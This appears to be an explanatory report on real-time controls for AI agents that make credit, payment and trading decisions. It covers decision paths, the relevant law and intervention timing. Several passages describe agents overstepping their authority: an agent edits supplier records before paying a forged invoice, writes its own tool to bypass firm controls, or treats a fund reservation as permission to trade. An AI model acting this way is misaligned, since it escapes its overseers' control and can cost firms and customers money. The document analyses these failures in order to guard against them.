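# Real-time governance of autonomous financial decisions: preventing wrong and non-compliant credit, payment and trading actions

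## How automated financial decisions are made and what greater autonomy changes

Banks, payment firms and trading firms rely on software to refuse loans, send money and place orders. Some of this software follows fixed rules, and some calculates a score from past data. More recently, firms have begun to adopt AI agents, which use an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carry them out through software tools. Real-time governance consists of the controls that check, change, delay or stop such decisions before their effect becomes final. Validation and audits are older, slower safeguards. Specialists validate a model by testing it before release and again at intervals, and auditors examine decisions that have already taken effect.

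All of these safeguards deal with two kinds of failure. A wrong decision fails its purpose or rests on false information, as when a bank pays a forged invoice. A non-compliant decision breaks a law, a regulation, a customer's instruction or the firm's own binding limits, even if it makes a profit.

### One invoice on its decision path

Suppose a bank owes £18,400 to the company that repairs its cash machines, and someone in the accounts team asks an AI agent to pay the invoice. The agent opens the invoice, finds the matching purchase order and looks up the supplier's bank details. An error in these input data can go undetected through every later step. If the invoice is forged, each of those steps may work as designed and still send the money to a thief.

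The agent uses the data to produce a proposal, which is a payment instruction with a payee, an account number, an amount and a date. At this point, nothing has happened outside the bank's own systems. A policy engine, which is software that compares proposed actions with written rules, then checks the proposal against the supplier's record, the agent's spending limit and the lists of people and firms the law forbids the bank to pay. It returns a decision to allow, refuse or escalate the payment. An escalated payment goes to a person, or to a stricter check, before it can proceed.

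If the answer is "allow", the bank releases the instruction into a payment system. This release is the commitment, because the bank has now told someone outside that it will pay. Settlement comes next, when the money moves to the supplier's bank. A reversal is any later attempt to undo the payment, and it usually needs help from the supplier, the supplier's bank or a court.

The decision path is the whole sequence from input data to reversal. An intervention point is any point on that path where a control can still change the outcome, and the point of finality is the moment after which the firm alone cannot undo the action. The time available to stop a decision varies widely. An instant payment can reach finality within seconds of commitment, while a lender may have days between approving a loan and paying it out.

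Loans and trades pass through the same stages. In lending, the application and credit file are the input data, and the signed agreement is the commitment. In trading, the commitment comes when an order matches another on the exchange, and the securities and cash typically change hands a day or two later.

An agent makes this process more complicated because it goes from proposal to effect more than once. To pay this invoice, it may search a mailbox, correct a supplier's address and write to a colleague, and each of these small actions has its own proposal and effect.

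### Four degrees of autonomy

The simplest automated decision follows a fixed rule. For example, a payment firm declines any card purchase that would take the customer over a daily limit. A programmer wrote the rule, anyone with access can read it, and the same input always gives the same answer.

At the next level of autonomy, a statistical model produces a score and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a lender's model, trained on past loans, estimates that an applicant has a 4% chance of default. A loan officer reads that number along with the rest of the file and can ignore the estimate.

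At the next degree the score takes effect automatically. The same lender might approve everyone below 3%, refuse everyone above 8% and send only the middle group to an officer. The model may be the same one the officer used, and just as accurate, but for most applicants no one now reviews the score before it takes effect. Several banks have built models that approve or decline requests for new credit or a higher credit line, mainly for cards and car loans, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. These models often draw on records of payment behaviour and cash flow as well as the traditional credit file.

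At the fourth degree, an agent chooses its own steps. For example, a fund manager might tell a trading agent to reduce the fund's exposure to the oil price. The agent could then scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions for execution, a sequence the Financial Stability Board lists among the uses firms are exploring. Nobody sets this sequence in advance, and the agent may choose a different one next time.

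The scale mixes two kinds of freedom that are worth separating. Software may be free to act on its output without a person's confirmation, or free to choose the steps it takes to produce that output. A high-frequency trading program sends thousands of orders unconfirmed but follows steps its programmers set. An agent that reads fifty documents and drafts a credit memo chooses its own steps, but the draft does not commit the bank to anything. The harder problems begin when a firm gives one system both kinds of freedom.

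### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Auditors sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops an action before it takes effect. For example, a £10,000 limit on an agent's payments blocks a payment of £18,400. A detective control finds a problem during or after the event, as when staff match the day's payments against the day's invoices and find a payment with no invoice. A corrective control repairs the damage, for instance by sending a recall request to the other bank or reviewing a loan application that the lender refused in error.

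A control's position on the decision path determines whether it is preventive. The same fraud-detection software is preventive if it runs before commitment and can hold a payment, and detective if it checks the log afterwards. Real-time governance covers preventive controls and any detective controls that work fast enough for a person or system to correct the action before it becomes final. For example, a trading firm that spots a mistaken order while it is still unmatched on the exchange can cancel it.

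Audits detect errors weeks or months after they occur. Validation is loosely preventive, since a model that fails its tests does not go live, but it tests the model on a sample of cases and does not check each payment before it leaves. Both remain useful. Validators catch models that are bad on average, auditors hold people accountable for what they did, and if an agent misfiles an invoice in January, the firm can still fix it in March. Every check that can stop an action also delays some legitimate customers. The case for intervening before an action takes effect therefore has to rest on what validators and auditors would miss, and greater autonomy adds to that in five ways.

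### What validators and auditors miss as autonomy grows

The most obvious change is speed. The Financial Stability Board reports that one medium-sized commercial bank cut the time to prepare a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, and a large insurer cut the time for a draft assessment, which had taken one to three days, to about 45 seconds. People still review both. But the old delays also gave people time to catch errors by chance. While an invoice waited, for example, the supplier might call about something else, or a colleague might notice that the account number looked odd. Validators measure how often a model is right, so their results don't reflect the loss of this time. Auditors receive a detailed record of a payment that someone could have caught during the old delay.

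At high volume, even a small error rate produces many wrong decisions. If a firm makes N decisions a day, a share p of them is wrong, and the fault takes T days to notice and fix, the firm makes N × p × T wrong decisions in the meantime. With 10,000 payments a day, an error rate of 0.1% and a quarterly review, that is 10,000 × 0.001 × 90, or 900 wrong payments. A validator would probably accept a system that is right 99.9% of the time, and an auditor who samples 60 payments at random has a 94% chance (0.999 to the power of 60) of finding no errors. Daily monitoring with immediate repair would cut the 900 wrong payments to 10, and only a check before each payment is committed could reduce the number further.

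Human clerks also make mistakes, quite possibly more than models do, but their mistakes tend to differ from one clerk to the next. A faulty model repeats the same mistake in every case of the same type until somebody changes the model.

The Financial Stability Board points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards its goal and go wrong at any of them. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a task of 300 steps has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). This figure overstates the risk of harm, since many errors have no effect and agents correct some of their own. But even an agent that is doing what its owner asked can take an unexpected action that creates a weakness, which grows as the agent keeps working inside a bank's systems (Galletti, 2026, *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*).

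Violations are harder to handle when each step is permitted. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a financial firm that must keep its advisory business separate from its trading business. An advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both steps are allowed. The trading agent's answer contains information related to the deal, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent broke a rule on its own, but together their actions breached the required separation.

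The cash-machine invoice can go wrong in much the same way. An email that appears to come from the repair company gives new bank details. The agent is allowed to update supplier records, so it enters them. It then proposes to pay the invoice, and the check compares the account number on the payment with the one in the supplier's record. They match because the agent changed the record two steps earlier. A validator who tested the record-keeping and the payment separately would have passed both, and an auditor who samples payments would see that this one matches the record.

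In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, says that ordinary control testing looks at single steps, such as transaction approvals or a user's access rights. For agents, he says, auditors have to test the full execution path, "including the unexpected paths". Even an audit of the full path comes after the money has gone. To stop the invoice payment when the agent proposes it, a control needs information about what the agent did to the supplier's record beforehand.

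Then there is behaviour that no test before release can cover. Kaptein and colleagues give five reasons for this:

- The same agent may take different steps on the same task from one run to the next.
- It picks its tools, and what to feed into them, as it goes along.
- The number of steps varies, from a handful to thousands in the cases they have seen.
- An agent that can write and run code can build itself a new tool, for example an email function that goes around the one the firm controls.
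- Agents hand work to other agents, so one agent's behaviour depends on another's.

Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and two of the three work for a vendor, Kyvvu. They also concede that few agents that companies now use can run code without constraint. The central claim holds even for agents that can't, however, and the Financial Stability Board independently reaches a similar view, that an agent's erroneous actions may appear only once it is in live use and are then very hard to detect as they happen.

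Even good testing can miss a failure rate that matters at scale. If a firm runs an agent through 1,000 test tasks and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At 10,000 tasks a day, that could still mean about 30 failures daily. The bound also assumes that live tasks resemble the test tasks, but fraudsters will try to present the agent with inputs it wasn't tested on, such as forged emails. The Financial Stability Board also warns that outside suppliers sometimes change the model beneath a product without adequate notice. Last year's validation may therefore not apply to the model now in use.

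A firm can reduce this problem by restricting what the agent can do. An invoice agent that uses three tools in a fixed order and cannot edit supplier records is close to an ordinary workflow program, which validators know how to test. But these restrictions also remove much of the flexibility that made the agent attractive. Firms that want to keep that flexibility have to rely on checks at the moment the agent acts.

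The model risk guidance that US federal bank regulators issued in April 2026 does not cover generative or agentic AI, though banks remain responsible for governing such systems (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026, *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*).

### Authority that grows by small steps

The fifth problem comes mainly from the people around the software, who can expand an agent's authority step by step without reviewing the overall result. Suppose the invoice agent starts in January by drafting payments for a clerk to release. By March the clerk has released several hundred drafts without changing one, so the team lets the agent send anything under £500 by itself. In June the queue is long before the half-year close, and the team raises the limit to £5,000. In September somebody lets the agent handle first-time suppliers too, because the person who handled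 them has left. Each change is reasonable, but by autumn the agent has powers that nobody would have granted in January and that nobody met to weigh.

Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep", in which financial firms deploy an agent to support decisions, then gradually relax the confirmations and raise the thresholds. The system ends up with high-risk powers but still has the governance of a cautious pilot. They quote an earlier account: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". When a customer later challenges the outcome, the product team owns the model, the engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance department owns the policy, but none of them can reconstruct who authorised the action. Joshi and colleagues consider creep and scattered accountability the dominant failures in practice, but their evidence for finance is a single account with no count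 of cases, so whether these failures are dominant remains an open question. The mechanism is still plausible, as the Financial Stability Board observes a more orderly version of the same process, in which firms often start using AI in non-critical operations and move it into critical ones as they grow comfortable with it.

Validators are unlikely to catch a gradual expansion of an agent's authority, because they look for changes in the model and the model has not changed. Auditors miss it too, because they compare each payment with the limit in force that day, and every payment complies. A real-time check on each payment does not help by itself either, since it only enforces the current limit. The firm has to treat each change in the agent's authority as a separate decision that a named person approves before it takes effect.

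Daly reports Dimitriadis's advice that corporate treasurers reassess their controls when they update a model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or widen an agent's mandate, with the effort in proportion to the risk. Nothing in this advice is specific to treasurers. The Financial Stability Board reports that some banks have started to certify agents for use within set boundaries and to record their permitted scope in a central inventory. These steps are most useful before the first small extension of an agent's mandate. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) argues that banks should establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene, as well as assess what the agent can do.

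### How far adoption has gone

How urgent this is depends on how many agents can make binding commitments for a firm. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board found that AI adoption in finance appeared to have accelerated since 2024, based on surveys and industry contacts by national authorities. Internationally active banks, large trading firms and asset managers, and payment providers were furthest along. Banks were moving quickly in fraud detection, document handling and internal controls, but more cautiously in core financial decisions. In trading, where algorithms have placed orders for years, there was little evidence that anyone used generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, to trade with full autonomy.

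The case studies in the same document support this. In each one described below, the software prepares something and a person takes the next step.

| Firm | What the software prepares | What people do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large international bank | An agent watches for new scam patterns and drafts detection rules | Fraud analysts review and approve every rule | Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, against the same period of 2025 |
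| Medium-sized commercial bank | Figures from financial documents and a draft credit narrative for small-business loans | Credit approvers use the draft as reference | Over 80% accuracy in extracting figures; approvers rated more than 70% of the content as valuable |
| Large regional bank | Warnings about small businesses whose cash flow is getting worse | Staff contact the borrower and may offer new terms | In 2022, warnings for over 95% of loans that went bad, at least three months before repayment trouble |
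| Large insurer | Draft preliminary assessments, for about 4,000 requests a month | Underwriters review the draft | Answers in under a minute |

The Financial Stability Board chose these cases to illustrate good practice and does not name the firms, so they indicate what is possible at well-run institutions but are weak evidence of what typical ones do. They also show that the distinction between preparing and executing a decision is less clear than it looks, because an agent that only prepares can still produce a wrong decision if a person trusts its draft. The fraud agent has helped write or update three quarters of its bank's card fraud rules. An analyst approves each rule once, and the rule then applies to card payments that no analyst reviews, in a bank that processes millions of payments a day. In the lending case, an accuracy of just over 80% means that nearly one in five extracted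 figures could be wrong, leaving the approver to catch the errors.

In autumn 2026, *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advised taking the larger claims "with a pinch of salt", because the industry has no clear definition of what it is counting and no way to measure the return. For governance, the lack of a definition matters more. If a bank counts a document assistant and a system that can release payments as two "agents", nobody can work out its exposure from the number it publishes.

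Meanwhile, customers have begun to use their own AI agents to execute transactions. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. By late October, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had all restricted or blocked third-party agents, according to Daly. The banks said they had difficulty distinguishing what a customer had authorised from what a rogue agent was doing. A block is a blunt preventive control because it also shuts out legitimate agents.

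International guidance changed over the same months. The June draft had suggested that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", but the final version of 15 October dropped the idea and called for closer human oversight of riskier uses, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The final version also advised firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters when firms decide whether to give an agent more authority. A manager who has watched a clerk handle small payments well for a year has some grounds for trusting that clerk with larger ones, since the same good sense will probably carry over. A year of clean £500 payments to familiar suppliers is much weaker evidence of how an agent will handle a new supplier, a larger sum and an unfamiliar email.

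## What counts as a wrong or non-compliant decision

A firm has to check separately whether a decision is wrong and whether it breaks a rule, because either fault can occur without the other. The four possible cases are a decision that is only wrong, only non-compliant, both, or neither.

| | Breaks no rule | Breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Serves its purpose and rests on true facts | A sound loan that later defaults | A profitable trade that exceeds a limit |
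| Fails its purpose or rests on false facts | A payment to a thief's account, made within every rule | A refusal based on another person's debts, with no lawful ground for automating it |

A lender approves a one-year loan of £10,000 to a borrower with an estimated 4% chance of default. Eight months later, the borrower's employer closes and the borrower stops repaying. The lender should still approve the same application if it received it again, because the estimate was accurate for borrowers of this kind, the interest rate covered the risk and the lender followed its own rules.

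A trading desk is allowed to hold at most £5 million of one company's shares. Its agent already holds £4.6 million, buys another £800,000 and sells those new shares at a 3% gain, making £24,000. The agent correctly predicted that the price would rise, but it broke a binding limit as soon as it bought more than £400,000. The firm set that limit to contain losses when prices fall, and nobody could know before the trade that the price would rise.

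The payment on the forged cash-machine invoice was wrong but broke no rule. The agent stayed within its spending limit and the thief was not on a sanctions list, but the £18,400 went to someone the bank did not owe. If the bank's rules had required staff to telephone a supplier before accepting new bank details, and the agent had skipped the call, the same payment would have been both wrong and non-compliant.

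A decision can be both wrong and non-compliant. Suppose a European lender's software wrongly refuses a loan because the applicant's credit file contains the unpaid debts of a stranger with the same name. The refusal is also non-compliant if nobody at the lender looks at the case and none of the legal exceptions that permit a fully automated refusal applies. If a loan officer had considered the file properly and believed it, the refusal might have been lawful, but it would still have been wrong.

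### Why a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision

Suppose the £10,000 loan pays £900 in interest, costs the lender £400 to fund and loses £6,000 if the borrower defaults. At a 4% chance of default, the expected profit is 0.96 × 900 − 0.04 × 6,000 − 400, or £224. At a 12% chance, the lender has an expected loss of £328. Approving the riskier loan at this price is a bad decision, even though the borrower has an 88% chance of repaying it. A lender that judged decisions only by their results would count the approval as a success whenever the borrower repaid.

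A default is still some evidence of a mistake. If a model scored every approved loan at a 4% risk of default, but one in twenty really carried a 12% risk, about 14% of defaults would come from those misjudged loans and the rest from loans the lender was right to make. Defaults across many loans are more informative. Among 1,000 independent loans at 4%, the lender should expect about 40 defaults, give or take 12, so 60 would be evidence that the estimates were too low. A recession could also produce 60, because it raises every borrower's risk at once.

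It is fairer to judge a decision by what the firm knew, or could have found out with a reasonable check, when it made the decision. No check on the day of the loan could have revealed that the employer would close eight months later. But the account already belonged to a thief on the day of the invoice payment, and one call to the repair company would have exposed the fraud. Real-time controls have to use this test because they act before the outcome is known. The firm also needs a record of the data as they stood at the time of the decision, because an auditor who opens a credit file after someone has corrected it cannot tell what data the lender's software used.

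### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate in any part of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because someone receives public assistance or has exercised their rights under consumer credit law. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. According to *12 CFR Part 1002*, a summary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the regulation, these rules cover both business and consumer credit and apply to changes in existing credit as well as refusals.

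From 1977 until this year, Regulation B recognised an "effects test" for disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral practice that disadvantaged a protected group could violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if the lender could not justify it, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed the test with effect from 21 July.

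The dispute is about how to read the statute. The bureau argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has found in other discrimination laws, and the Court has never ruled on whether this Act covers effects. The 1977 regulation relied instead on congressional committee reports. The bureau acknowledges those reports, including a Senate report that said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reply that the bureau is rejecting 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

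Four organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the last written argument is due on 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and suggests that the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau. Until a court decides otherwise, the new version of the rule applies to lenders.

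Intentional discrimination still violates the Act, even when a lender uses a proxy such as postcodes to exclude a racial group. If a model learns from past loans that postcodes predict default, and the same people lose out without anyone intending it, the lender does not violate the Act as the bureau now reads it. Mortgages are different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The same model, with the same gap between groups, could therefore be lawful for car loans but open to challenge for home loans.

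### Credit in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The main difficulty has been identifying which step is the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete what she believed was incorrect. It told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weighting of each factor secret. It said that its clients, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

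The CJEU (2023), the European Union's highest court, held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The German court had also pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender, which would have that duty, would not have the information.

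The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an automated decision can be unlawful even if the person never objects. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

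Article 22 may therefore still apply to a refusal even if a loan officer signed it. The ruling concerned a score from an outside agency, but its reasoning seems to apply to a lender's own model too if loan officers almost never depart from it. The judges did not say how often a lender must depart from a score before the score stops counting as the decision.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a person can learn about an automated decision after it is made. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court saw the mismatch between this information and the assessment as a clear sign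 that the information was factually wrong.

The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be good enough for her to contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Austrian courts had found the company in breach for failing to explain, and no court ruled that the refusal itself rested on false data. A firm can therefore be in breach even when a refusal is accurate, if it cannot explain how it reached the decision.

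According to the leasing industry association Leaseurope, the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk any AI system meant to evaluate a natural person's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud. A system that scores only companies is therefore not covered. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. A scoring system already in service by then will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

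The boundaries of the high-risk category are still provisional. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft treats consumer and mortgage scoring as high-risk even when a third party supplies the model, but not a system used solely for pricing. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), warns that companies selling general-purpose AI may not escape the category merely by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service. The classification imposes duties on the firms that build and use the system, such as arranging human oversight, but does not determine whether a particular refusal is lawful.

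### Payments

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The directive also treats a payment as correctly executed if the money reaches the account number the payer supplied, even if the account belongs to someone other than the intended payee. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account and warn the payer if it doesn't, but the payer can still go ahead. A customer deceived by a fraudster can therefore authorise a payment that defeats the customer's own purpose.

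Sanctions law forbids some payments even if the customer wants to make them. In the United States, a bank can face a civil penalty for paying a sanctioned person even if it did not know who the payee was. The ban also covers companies that are not on a sanctions list if sanctioned people together own at least half of them.

Money-laundering rules are less definite. US banks must report cash transactions above a fixed amount, long set at $10,000. They must also report transactions they have reason to suspect involve the proceeds of crime. A customer who splits up deposits to avoid the cash report commits an offence called structuring, although each deposit would be lawful by itself.

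### Trading

A trader manipulates a market by giving others a false picture of supply, demand or price. One form is spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts them, so that other traders react to demand that does not exist. Cancelling an order is normally legal, but US law makes it an offence to place one intending to cancel it. That test is hard to apply to an agent that chose its own steps, because there may be no person who planned the cancellations. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals, so the authorities do not always have to prove intent.

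Firms also have duties to their clients. Under the US Regulation Best Interest, a broker who recommends an investment to a retail customer must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in that customer's best interest. The recommendation can be unlawful even if the investment makes money, for example if a broker advises a retired client to put their savings into a speculative fund that happens to rise.

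Other rules apply to the order itself, whatever the strategy behind it. US brokers with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds and orders that appear to have the wrong price or size.

### Which tests software can settle in time

A real-time control works only if it can recognise a violation before the action takes effect. Some violations are defined by exact rules, which software can apply to a single action. Others are defined by standards that need judgement, or by a pattern across several actions.

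| | Exact rule | Standard that needs judgement | Property of a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | A US credit score uses no protected characteristic except age | Whether someone chose a neutral criterion as a substitute for race | Disparate impact in mortgage lending |
| Payments | The payee is on a sanctions list | Whether there is reason to suspect money laundering | Deposits split to avoid a cash report |
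| Trading | An order would exceed a position limit | Whether a recommendation is in the client's best interest | Repeated orders and cancellations that mislead other traders |

Software can check an exact rule in a fraction of a second, but the result may be wrong if the data are. A sanctions list may spell a name differently from the payment instruction, and the ownership records behind the 50% test may be years old. Even a simple limit can fail if two agents act at once. Suppose the desk already holds £4.6 million of shares and two agents each propose to buy another £300,000 at the same moment. Each check projects a holding of £4.9 million and allows the order, so the desk ends up with £5.2 million, which is over the limit. To prevent this, the control has to reserve room under the limit as it approves each order.

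Standards such as best interest are harder to check because they depend on facts and reasons that may not be in any database. The same is true of the UK's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Software can check preconditions, such as whether the firm has an up-to-date record of the client's income and goals, and escalate the case if they aren't met. A firm can also write an exact rule, such as refusing any leveraged fund to a client who needs the money within two years. That rule is quick to apply, but it will block some suitable investments and allow some unsuitable ones. An AI model could assess each case more flexibly, but it would be predicting how a regulator or court would judge the case, and some of its predictions would be wrong.

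A control can recognise some patterns earlier than others. If a customer makes four cash deposits of $9,500 in a week, software that keeps the customer's history can flag the third or fourth before the bank accepts it. Software can likewise use a trading desk's history of cancelled orders to flag its next order. Each pattern involves a single customer or desk, so the next action is a sensible place to intervene.

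Disparate impact is different because it exists only across many applicants. Suppose a mortgage lender approves 60% of one racial group and 45% of another. Software cannot lawfully close that gap by approving the next applicant because of their race, since that would be intentional discrimination. The lender has to change the model or the criteria. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) treats a limit on approval gaps as a constraint on a lender's whole set of decisions, which can be violated even when every component passes its own check. The paper also cites Regulation B as a source of liability for discriminatory effects. The regulation's text no longer supports this, but the paper's argument still applies to mortgages.

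Lenders often lack the data on group membership needed to measure such a gap. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act partly address this by letting more firms use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards.

Article 22 of the GDPR is hard to apply to a single credit refusal. Software can record whether a person reviewed the refusal, but the SCHUFA ruling depended on how banks acted on credit scores in almost all cases. To know whether the score has become the decision, a lender therefore has to track how often its officers depart from it.

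### Correct but unauthorised actions

An agent can have all its facts right, break no specific prohibition and still do something nobody gave it permission to do. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an order system that reserves money for a trade the firm is considering. An agent later treats the reservation as permission to send the order. The money is available and the trade may be a good one, but nobody has checked the order against the live price and the risk limits, as final approval requires.

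An action taken without approval is non-compliant if the law, the customer or the firm's own binding limits require approval first. A policy engine that only looks for forbidden actions would let it through. The engine also has to check for a valid permission and refuse the action if it finds none. This check can be an exact rule as long as the firm has written down who may approve what, and for how long.

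Permissions can also expire or combine in unintended ways. Tang and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up a fee correctly but quotes it to a customer after the fee schedule has changed. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out that individually valid permissions can combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised, as when the invoice agent edited a supplier's record before paying.

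It is unclear how common this failure is. Tang and colleagues, two of whom work for the crypto exchange Binance and the company OpenAsk, draw on three incidents at one unnamed digital-asset platform and do not estimate a rate. In the incident they describe most fully, a customer-service agent gave an accurate answer about identity checks and repeated it when the customer asked again later. They treat the repetition as unauthorised, though it looks more like poor service. The danger is easier to see in their trading examples, but these are illustrations.

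Spoken instructions cause particular trouble because they can leave out necessary details. One example is an instruction to "relax drawdown checks for institutional accounts after-hours", where a drawdown is a fall in an account's value from its peak. The speaker may well have the authority to change the checks, but the instruction does not specify the period over which to measure the fall, what proves that an account is institutional, or how to restore the old checks if something goes wrong. Different agents could turn the same words into different limits, so a person with the right authority needs to approve the exact written rule before it takes effect.

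## When a decision can still be stopped, and when stopping it is worth the cost

A control can recognise a bad payment and still fail to stop it, if the answer comes after the money has gone. For a control to work in time,

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time left before the point of finality.

Suppose fraud software flags a payment in a tenth of a second, a clerk needs six minutes to look into it, and the payment system takes a second to withdraw it. Stopping the payment then takes just over six minutes, which is fast enough if it leaves tonight but far too slow if it becomes final in nine seconds.

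Firms need to apply this condition to their slow cases as well as the average. If a check must return a result within 100 milliseconds and does so 99% of the time, 100,000 out of 10 million payments get no result in time. The firm has to decide in advance whether those payments go through.

### How much time there is

Loan refusals leave the most time to stop a mistake. A US lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, notification occurs when the lender delivers or mails the notice. Until then, the lender can correct a mistaken refusal without the applicant seeing it. It can also reverse the refusal later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house or the car.

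For most digital payments, firms allow 50 to 100 milliseconds for the whole fraud decision, including the data lookup, according to Security Boulevard's *Fraud Prevention Is a Latency Game* (2026). The card network's scoring can take a little longer. Mastercard's *Risk decisioning* gives a response time of 125 milliseconds for one of its fraud scores.

A euro instant transfer must arrive within ten seconds by law, and within nine under the scheme rules described in the European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*. Timing starts when the payer's bank receives the instruction. The payer's bank has only part of the nine seconds for its checks, because the clearing system and the payee's bank also need time.

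The time a firm has to stop a blockchain transfer or an exchange order starts when the firm sends it, and the firm chooses when to do that. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, contrasts a trading signal, which can be wrong without immediately moving assets, with a wallet signature, which changes rights and obligations. Once a firm has signed and broadcast a transfer, it usually has to rely on the recipient to send the money back. Bitcoin adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes, and a cautious recipient may wait an hour for six blocks, but that wait protects the recipient and gives the sender no right to cancel. An exchange can match an incoming order in well under a millisecond, but if nobody takes the other side, the firm may have hours to cancel it.

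| Action | Time to stop it | Checks that fit | Checks that are too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US loan refusal | Up to 30 days | Rules, models, a second loan officer, a call to the applicant | A quarterly audit |
| Card payment | About 0.1 seconds | Rules and a fast fraud score | Any person, and most AI models that reason through text |
| Euro instant transfer | Part of 9 seconds | Rules, fraud scores, perhaps a short AI check | A reviewer or a phone call |
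| Blockchain transfer | As long as the firm likes before signing, usually none afterwards | Any check before signing | Monitoring of the public ledger |
| Exchange order | As long as the price allows before sending, perhaps under a millisecond afterwards | Order limits, and a person for large or unhurried orders | Cancelling an order that matches at once |

Written rules can be checked in the time available in every row of the table. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) measured a policy engine that took single-digit microseconds to make a decision. A rule that needs a customer's history or a supplier's record takes longer, because the software has to fetch the data first.

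A firm that makes a payment on its own behalf has more time to check it than the table suggests. The bank with the cash-machine invoice can spend a day checking the invoice before submitting the instant transfer, which starts the nine seconds. A bank handling a customer's instant transfer does not have this option, though some countries' payment rules let it hold suspicious payments.

Once a payment is final, the same timing condition applies to recovering the money. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. According to central bank figures, the bank's recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims in 2025. In one case, the people running the receiving accounts passed the money on two to four minutes after it arrived. Notice from one bank to another alone takes one to three minutes, and the simulator assumes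 that even the faster group of victims typically needs about 20 minutes to report a fraud. By then the money has usually left the first account.

### When blocking is worth it

Let p be the probability that a payment is bad, L the loss if it goes through and C the cost of stopping a good one. Allowing the payment costs pL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)C. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

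p > C / (C + L).

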